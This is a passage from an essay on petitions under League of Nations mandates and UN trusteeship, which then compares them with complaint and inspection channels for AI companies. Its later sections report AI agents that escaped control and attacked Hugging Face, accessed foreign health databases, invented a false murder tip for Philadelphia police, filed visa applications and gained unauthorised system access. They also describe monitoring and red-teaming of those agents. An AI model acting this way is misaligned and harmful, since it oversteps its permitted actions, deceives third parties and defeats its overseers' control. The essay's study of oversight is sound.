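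The League Council passed a resolution on the Bahá'ís' case on 4 March 1929. When the Commission asked about progress that November, Britain's representative said that Iraq had offered the Bahá'ís money and they had refused it. According to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Sixteenth Session* (1929), they had considered petitioning again but agreed, after talking to British officials, that it would not be in their interests.

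In June 1931 the Bahá'ís still did not have the house. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) describe a plan, reportedly acceptable to the Bahá'ís, to expropriate it and turn it into a public dispensary. The compensation would go to the people who had won the biased judgment, and parliament had not yet approved the money. Orts remarked that the Bahá'ís were easily satisfied if they were content with this.

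Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner, answered that no higher court existed to reverse the judgment, so ordering the winners out would itself have been illegal. This was a fair objection to a simple eviction, but it does not explain why Iraq could not expropriate the house and later give it to the Bahá'ís. Britain had suggested this before the petition reached Geneva, and Iraq had refused for fear of riots. The dispensary plan partly followed the suggestion, so the League's pressure probably had some effect. But the mandate ended in October 1932, and the Bahá'ís never recovered the house.

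The petition had more influence as evidence in 1931, when Britain wanted the League to agree that Iraq was ready for independence. Orts and Rappard repeatedly brought up the Bahá'ís when they asked how Iraq would treat its minorities. Rappard pointed out that after independence nobody could appeal to the League about such an injustice. Humphrys answered that courts in other countries might also occasionally award disputed property to the wrong person, and that this was the only Iraqi judgment in eleven years whose justice Britain had questioned.

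### Togoland and the plebiscite

The Ewe petitioners asked Britain and France to unite their people, whom the border between the two Togolands divided. Neither an official nor a court could grant that request. The United Nations gave the petitioners hearings, missions and repeated debates. The Trusteeship Council adopted the resolution *The Ewe and Togoland unification problem* on 25 November 1952, almost five years after Olympio's first appearance. By then Britain and France had set up joint advisory bodies to deal with the problems the border caused, but they would not move the border.

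The resolution's title covers two different demands, uniting the Ewe and uniting the two Togolands. Many Ewe lived outside both trust territories, in the Gold Coast colony. Uniting the Ewe would have meant taking land from the Gold Coast and splitting each Togoland in two. If the Togolands were united instead, the Gold Coast's Ewe would be left on the other side of a border. In the north of British Togoland, many people had relatives in the Gold Coast and little reason to want a state that the Ewe might dominate. Britain and France could cite these disagreements whenever a petitioner described a single people who all wanted the same thing.

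British Togoland voted on 9 May 1956, observed by a UN commissioner. Voters could choose union with the Gold Coast, which was about to become independent, or separation from it and continued trusteeship. Unification with French Togoland was not on the ballot, so people who wanted it had to vote for separation and hope that unification would follow. Union won by 93,095 votes to 67,492, or 58 per cent to 42. In Ho and Kpandu, the southern districts where most of the territory's Ewe lived, about 70 per cent chose separation, but large majorities for union in the north outweighed their votes.

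The result depended on treating British Togoland as a single unit, defined by a colonial boundary. Petitioners had argued for years that such boundaries should not decide their future. The UN Charter required respect for the wishes of "the peoples concerned" but gave no way to identify them. Counting the south separately would have honoured the Ewe vote but split the territory, and northerners with kin across the old colonial border could have made the same complaint in reverse.

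Petitioners did better in French Togoland. In October 1956 France held its own referendum on a new status for the territory and asked the United Nations to end the trusteeship, but the General Assembly would not do so on that basis. France then accepted an election under UN supervision in April 1958. Olympio's party won, and he led the country to independence two years later. France would probably not have invited foreign observers to an election in an ordinary colony. However, the border that the Ewe had petitioned against is now the border between Ghana and Togo.

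| Step | Meru | Bahá'ís of Baghdad | Ewe and Togoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Receipt** | Yes, before the eviction | Yes, despite the rule on courts | Yes |
| **Reasoned answer** | From the Trusteeship Council; none from the Assembly | Yes, in their favour | Several resolutions |
| **Inquiry** | Questioning in New York | Questioning of Britain's representative | Hearings and visiting missions |
| **Recommendation** | Compensation, and consent in future schemes | Redress without delay | A plebiscite in British Togoland |
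| **Change in conduct** | A new tribal constitution; no land | A plan for a dispensary; no house | A UN-observed plebiscite and election; no unification |

In all three cases the supervisor took the complaint seriously, but none of the petitioners got what they had asked for. Petitioners could fail even with the trustee's support. Britain, the Commission and the League Council all supported the Bahá'ís, but the Iraqi government held the house and feared its own public more than it feared the League. Recommendations worked best where the trustee could follow them without taking anything from a powerful group. Returning Ngare Nanyuki meant moving thirteen European ranchers, whereas giving the Meru a council took nothing from the settlers.

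### What historians make of it

Historians disagree about whether results like these made supervision worthwhile. In *The Guardians*, a history of the League's mandates, Susan Pedersen (2015) argues that the system changed the conditions under which the ruling powers worked, because they had to explain and defend themselves before an international audience. She does not claim that people in the mandates were better governed than other colonial subjects.

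The Meru case supports this up to a point. Mathieson told the Fourth Committee that the Tanganyika government had published a White Paper on the eviction to calm the disquiet over what Japhet was saying in New York. An ordinary colonial government would have had less need to do so. Lloyd plainly did not want to defy an Assembly resolution and asked members to spare Britain the embarrassment. But the publicity came too late to save any of the huts. The government knew that the petition was on its way to an international body and still went ahead with the eviction within four months.

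Other historians look at what petitioning did for the petitioners. Meredith Terretta (2012) studied Cameroonian nationalists who sent thousands of petitions to the United Nations. She shows that they used the Charter and the language of human rights to connect local grievances with a campaign for independence, and that this won them allies abroad. Japhet's speaking tour fits this account. He had not recovered the land, but he returned with a story that people in other districts could recognise. Terretta also records the disappointment that followed. Her title, *We Had Been Fooled into Thinking that the UN Watches over the Entire World*, gives the petitioners' view, and France's bans show that petitioning gave them little protection.

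Antony Anghie, a scholar of international law, is more critical. In *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005), he argues that the mandates continued the colonial relationship through a new kind of institution. Under the mandates, he argues, foreign rule came to look like expert management for people considered not yet ready for sovereignty, while the economic interests behind it remained. Much of the Trusteeship Council's resolution on the Meru seems to fit this argument. Council members accepted that the land plan was good for Africans as a whole and treated the Meru's refusal partly as a problem for education. Although the resolution expressed regret, the governor could then present it as support for his policy.

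Julius Heise (2024) is similarly suspicious in the case of Togoland. In *Securitising Decolonisation*, he argues that Britain and France silenced the unification movement by presenting it as a security threat. On this view, the many hearings are poor evidence that anyone was listening. His argument helps explain why unification, which the United Nations debated for nine years, was not on the ballot in 1956, but it explains less well why France accepted an election that Olympio could win.

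These accounts are partly compatible, since the same hearing can embarrass a government, help a nationalist find an audience, and make foreign rule look respectable. They disagree about whether supervision mainly prolonged foreign rule by making it acceptable, as Anghie's account implies, or shortened it by helping its opponents. In the Meru case the second effect looks stronger, because the Council's resolution did not reconcile the Meru to the eviction. The Bahá'í case better supports Anghie, since the League declared the Bahá'ís' complaint just and then let Iraq leave its supervision with the injustice uncorrected.

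### What the cases cannot show

Someone had to write each of these petitions, pay for it and accept the risk of signing it. The Meru had an organised union, a lawyer and enough money to send a man to New York twice. Those advantages are why historians can study their case, and people without them are mostly missing from the records. The same land plan required some Chagga families to move from the land between the mountains. According to *Meru*, they agreed to go, but the petitions would not show whether they preferred the new land or thought resistance was hopeless.

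A case study also cannot show what the trustee would have done without outside supervision. The natural comparison is with ordinary colonies, where inhabitants had no right to petition the United Nations. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, and the neighbouring British colonies of Uganda and Kenya followed in 1962 and 1963. The Gold Coast, most of which was never under trusteeship, became independent three years before French Togoland. Differences this small could easily have other causes. Kenya had far more European settlers than Tanganyika and had been through a war, while the Gold Coast was richer than its neighbours and had a strong nationalist party.

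The comparison may also miss the most useful effect of supervision, which is deterrence. After 1952 any official in Tanganyika who wanted to move a village knew that the Trusteeship Council had called for collective consent and that the last eviction had reached the General Assembly. If some of them dropped their plans for that reason, the villagers kept their land and had no reason to petition.

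## Complaint and inspection where companies hold AI for humanity

A few companies now build powerful AI systems and say they do so for the benefit of all people. Most of those people had no part in choosing the companies and cannot dismiss them, as was true of the Samoans and the Meru under their trustees. This is only an analogy, since no law treats an AI company as the successor to a mandatory power, but it helps in working out where people harmed by a company can complain and who can check the company's account of itself.

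### Two promises to humanity

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made its promise in the language of trusts, writing in its *Charter* (2018) that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary must put another person's interests first. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the business, OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, may make profits but must also pursue a stated public purpose. The Foundation received only about a quarter of the shares, but it can appoint and remove all the company's directors.

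Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, whose stated aim is to develop AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It gave a separate body the power to choose a majority of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), that body's trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust gives humanity fewer rights than a child has in McNair's model of a trust. It is a "purpose trust", which serves a goal and has no named beneficiaries who could go to court. As Anthropic described it in 2023, only the company and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could enforce it. A supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' agreement.

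State attorneys general can enforce OpenAI's promise from outside because they oversee charities. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions with OpenAI before its reorganisation went ahead. These conditions are the closest thing either company has to a trusteeship agreement. The public authorities and OpenAI settled the terms between them, much as governments did for the mandates.

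### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

Dissatisfied customers can leave an AI company, but it can also harm people who are not its customers. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human direction) attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the agents came from OpenAI's own experiments and the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Cancelling ChatGPT would not have protected Hugging Face's customers from the attack.

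The analogy is weakest on the kind of power involved. New Zealand could deport Nelson, and Britain could pull down the huts at Ngare Nanyuki, but AI companies have no police or prisons. Most people they affect also have a government that is separate from the companies and could pass laws against them, whereas the only government the Meru had was the one evicting them. A Californian with a grievance therefore needs a special channel for complaints less than a Tanganyikan did. A Kenyan needs one more than a Californian does, because the companies answer mainly to American authorities that Kenyans do not elect.

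The companies also have no equivalent of a mandate's text. A mandatory power could not change the terms of its mandate alone, and a petitioner could quote an article that the power had broken. "The benefit of humanity" is so broad that a company could use it to defend almost any decision, whether to release a model quickly or to hold it back.

There is also no single supervisor. State attorneys general, a White House task force, European regulators and the courts each oversee part of what the companies do. Someone with a complaint may struggle to find the right office, and each office can decide that the matter belongs to another. But a company would also find it harder to block all of these offices than to block one. Petitioners from the trust territories gained a similar advantage when they could go to the Fourth Committee after the Trusteeship Council turned them down.

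It was hard enough to say who "the peoples concerned" were in Togoland, and humanity has no boundary. It includes people who want AI to develop faster and people who want companies to stop building it. Nobody can hold a plebiscite among them, so no complainant can show that they have humanity's support. The case for examining a complaint therefore has to rest on what happened to the complainant or what they know.

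The last difference is that trusteeship was supposed to end, so petitioners could ask when it would. The companies have promised people benefits from AI, but have set no date for anyone else to take charge of it.

### Where a complaint can go

The easiest place to complain is the company itself. OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports from users about harmful output and from security researchers about flaws. Reporting to the company is probably the quickest route when it would want to fix the problem anyway. Companies can also learn from these reports about things they have missed. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

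The company that receives a report also judges it. The League made petitioners go through the mandatory power, but it expected that power to forward the petition to Geneva. A user's report to an AI company normally stays with the company unless the user also writes to someone else.

Under Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, a national regulator that checks products on sale. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under Article 86, if an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision that significantly affects someone, such as refusing them a loan, that person can ask it to explain what part the system played.

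Under the Act's original timetable, both rights applied from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for many high-risk systems to as late as December 2027, so the right to an explanation could have little to apply to until then. The two rights suit different complaints. A rejected borrower needs an explanation from the bank, while someone whose website was damaged by an AI company's test needs a regulator that can question the company. For developers of general-purpose models, that regulator is mainly the Commission's AI Office. Article 89 gives businesses that build products on these developers' models a right to complain about the developers, but it does not mention the public.

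In the United States, an old rule usually leaves it to the attorney general, not members of the public, to sue a charity such as OpenAI for betraying its charitable purpose. Charities serve the public at large, and they might face constant lawsuits if anyone could sue. Californians can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, which is in effect a petition.

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and a donor to it, tried to enforce its purpose himself. He accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of breaching a charitable trust by turning the nonprofit into a for-profit business. Michigan Public (2026) reported that he wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit foundation, Altman removed, and the for-profit company broken up. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to reject his claims. According to Fortune (2026), it found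 that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed the claims as untimely. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had broken its promise. The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

The case shows how hard it would be for an ordinary beneficiary to sue. OpenAI's lawyer argued that Musk's gifts had no conditions, so he had no charitable trust to enforce. Someone who had given OpenAI nothing would have an even weaker case. The deadline for suing might also be a problem for outsiders, who can discover a breach only after the company makes it visible. Musk had been one of OpenAI's leaders and could afford one of the most expensive lawsuits in the industry, but he still got no ruling on the main question.

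California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without anyone's permission. On 16 November 2026 he sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over OpenAI's safety practices and the attack on Hugging Face. He accuses them of misleading the public and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He based the case on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than on the Foundation's duties as a charity. Those laws would apply equally to a company that had made no promises to humanity.

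The court could give the state much more than the Trusteeship Council could give a petitioner. According to Xinhua, Bonta wants binding orders to end the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, restitution, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The court could find many more violations if it counted the people the company had misled, but the binding orders would probably matter most.

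OpenAI disputes the accusations. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. No court has yet tested either account.

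Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, even a supervisor with legal power to demand documents can depend on what the company chooses to hand over, much as the Mandates Commission did.

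The people who suffered from the incidents have no direct part in the case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The patients whose information was in those databases cannot vote for California's attorney general, and he does not represent them. They could not have made him sue, though they may benefit if he wins.

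There are even fewer places to take complaints about the whole direction of AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is in effect a well-informed petition, but no rule requires anyone to register it, hear its signatories or answer it. The Trusteeship Council treated petitions on general questions only slightly better in the 1950s.

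Employees' warnings can still have an effect when others use them. In its case against OpenAI, California quotes current and former employees who saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control. The Mandates Commission used petitions similarly when it drew questions from them without granting the petitioners' requests.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, sent the Philadelphia police an invented lead about a real, unsolved murder. Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. It was not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026, a blog post that quotes Anthropic's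 report).

One of the pages was on a police website that collects tips about murders. The model filled in the form without leaving a name or contact details. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

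Nobody knew about the tip for more than ten weeks, so nobody could have complained. Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), a blog post that cites a local television station. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). It published its report on 9 October.

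The League's petitioners had one advantage over the Philadelphia police, because a man banished by a governor knew what had been done to him and who had done it. When an AI system does harm through an ordinary web form, the victim may not notice the harm, or may notice it without learning its cause. The company that caused it may then be the only possible source of the information needed for a complaint.

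Once they knew, the police had the best opportunity to complain. They called the delay "unacceptable" and said publicly that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Their officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). They got a good deal of attention, but a big-city police department can get a meeting and newspaper coverage without any formal right to either.

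The murder victim's relatives also had a reason to object, since a false lead can waste detectives' time and raise false hopes. They could have written to Anthropic or to Pennsylvania's attorney general, but neither would have had to give them a hearing. They could also have sued, but they would have struggled to prove a loss because no detective had acted on the tip.

If the spam filter had let the tip through, the person least able to complain might have been a man who lived on the street it mentioned. Because the tip was anonymous, detectives could have questioned him about a murder without being able to say who had accused him. He would have had the most serious grievance of anyone, but he would not have known that an AI company was responsible.

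The outcome was better than the available channels would suggest. Anthropic changed its conduct before the police had made their complaint public. It was adjusting its training, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour. The company disclosed other cases too in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and said it had notified every government agency involved. It deserves credit for reporting something that would probably have stayed in a spam folder. But all of this depended on the company finding the tip, judging that it mattered and deciding to report it.

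The federal government responded by trying to make such reports compulsory. Anthropic had told the State Department on 8 October that one of its test models had submitted 19 visa applications through a public form in August and one in May. None went any further. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, whose name uses the administration's term for AI, then declared that companies had to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. They must also notify the affected parties, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026).

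A duty to notify is the right place to start, because people have to know about an injury before they can complain about it. But the White House statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). It is also unclear whether "affected parties" would include the murdered person's family or only the police department that owned the form.

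### Inspection by agreement and by law

Victims may not know they have been harmed, so someone has to look for harms that nobody has reported. At present the companies do most of this searching. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of what its models did during tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a fourth case, from January, in a group of records that Anthropic's staff came across in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

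Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed, of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other cases as serious. The fourth case had emerged before METR read anything, because Anthropic had to organize its records for an outsider. The impending arrival of a visiting mission may have similarly affected New Zealand's plans for Samoa.

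The search also shows why a company's own inspection is not enough. Anthropic decided how serious a case had to be, and one of its models did much of the reading. The false murder tip fell below that threshold and came out a month later. Those choices may have been sensible, since no human staff could read 9.2 million transcripts, but an outside inspector might have set a different threshold.

OpenAI let outsiders go further in 2026. According to METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They had deep access, and METR published the results in October. The test compares well with a visiting mission's few weeks in a territory but, like a mission, it needed the agreement of the body under inspection.

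Other arrangements, in force or proposed, depend less on the company's goodwill:

| Arrangement | Why the company lets inspectors in | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review at OpenAI | It agreed to this review | Finished and published |
| Auditors promised to the White House | It signed a voluntary accord | Due by 31 December 2026 |
| Illinois audits | State law requires them | Begin in 2028 |
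| Dario Amodei's plan | Federal law would require it | A proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal law would require it | A discussion draft |

The White House accord dates from 29 September 2026. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may have to start work without them. The companies will also hire their own auditors, whereas no administering authority ever chose the members of a visiting mission that was to inspect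 it.

Illinois took a firmer approach in July 2026 with the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company will not be able to postpone an audit by withholding consent. The audits will also be more frequent than the Trusteeship Council's visiting missions were, but AI is developing fast enough that much can change between them.

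Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to permanent inspection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that would place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators in those companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so people harmed by a model could sue if they found out what had happened. The draft has only one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

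Evaluators who were always on site would see what happens between visits, which the UN's missions could not. But they would also share offices with the people they were watching and rely on them for explanations, as the missions relied on district officers. Rotating the evaluators, and having someone other than the company appoint and pay them, would reduce the risk that they become too sympathetic to it.

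A company that invites inspectors may show them things that lawmakers would not have thought to require, whereas a company facing a subpoena hands documents to its lawyers first. New Zealand's invitation in 1947 led to the most thorough of the missions to Samoa. Agreement works best alongside a law that sets the minimum inspectors are entitled to see and leaves the company free to show more, because without the law the companies with the most to hide can decline inspection.

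### Building a better channel

The trusteeship record suggests fairly specific rules for a complaints system covering AI companies. The most obvious is that people should be able to complain to an independent office, which would send the company a copy and set a deadline for its reply. The League routed petitions through the trustee, but this was never necessary for a fair answer.

Companies should also have to keep a register of the incidents they discover and the complaints they receive, and report the totals to the office. The League did not ask the mandatory powers for such a record, so it was unlikely to notice when a petition was missing. The dispute over whether OpenAI had 27 incidents to report or more than 80 reflects the same problem, and a register with a common definition of an incident would have settled most of it. Where an incident affects an identifiable person, the company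 should have to tell that person as well as the organisation whose website or database was involved.

When an office questions a company about a complaint, it should let the complainant respond before it decides. The Mandates Commission denied Nelson that chance in 1928. A modern office could offer it cheaply by video call or letter, and could hold the session in private if the subject was sensitive.

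Somebody also needs the power to order a pause. The Trusteeship Council had no such power, and the Meru lost their land while their petition was pending. An AI company can finish a dangerous test, or delete its logs, long before an office deals with a complaint about it. Courts can already issue temporary orders, but a complainant has to find a lawyer and persuade a judge. An office that could at least order a company to preserve its records would help people who cannot do either.

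A company should not be able to decide who may complain about it, as France in effect could in the French Cameroons. An AI company can close a user's account, dismiss an employee or end a researcher's access, sometimes for good reasons. Those people may know more about the company's faults than anyone else, so an independent office should accept their complaints and judge the evidence for itself.

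Inspectors need to be able to come at short notice after a serious incident, because yearly audits would still leave gaps, though shorter ones than those between the UN's regular missions. The law could allow an extra inspection whenever a company reports an incident above a certain severity, or when the independent office receives several credible complaints about the same problem.

Finally, political complaints should get an answer, which neither the League nor the Trusteeship Council reliably gave them. A system that handled reports of offensive chatbot replies but not petitions like *Pacing the Frontier* would repeat that pattern. The office would not have to decide who is right, but it could publish the main arguments in such petitions, with the number of people behind each, and require the companies to reply in public.

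### Objections

All this would cost money, and small developers would be least able to afford it. That is a good reason to limit the full system to the largest companies, as Illinois does with its audits. Complainants who could not pay for a journey like Japhet's would benefit more from free advice and remote hearings than from a formal right to be heard.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty, because an inspector's report can reveal a company's methods to its competitors or a weakness to criminals. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly because doing so might have exposed vulnerabilities in their systems and partly because they had asked not to be named. But trusteeship shows the risk of making exceptions for security. The Trusteeship Council exempted only one territory from some of its rules on petitions, and that was where the United States tested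 nuclear weapons. The people living there needed a supervisor more than most. For AI, secrecy can justify limits on what inspectors publish and on who may become one, but it is a poor reason to keep them out of the places where a company does its most dangerous work.

An open channel would also attract an enormous number of complaints. The Trusteeship Council struggled with 35,000 letters from the Cameroons, and AI can now write that many in minutes. The false tip in Philadelphia was a machine-written message in a channel meant for human witnesses. A filter caught it, but a filter that rejects anonymous messages with few details could also reject a genuine one from a frightened person. A ban on anonymous complaints, like the League's, would silence the same person. An independent office could ask complainants to prove to it that they are real people, while keeping their names from the company.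 It would still have to sort the complaints, and people would need to be able to see how it did so.

The hardest objection is that a complaints office might make the companies' power look more legitimate than it is. Anghie's criticism of the mandates would apply, because a company could cite the office as proof that humanity had a say, when people could only object after the company had made its decisions. Supporters can answer that the injured would have nothing without the office, and that Japhet used his hearings to turn people against British rule. But if the office could only settle small grievances, and no complaint could ever stop a company from training or releasing a model, the critics would be right that the office served to make the companies' power look legitimate.
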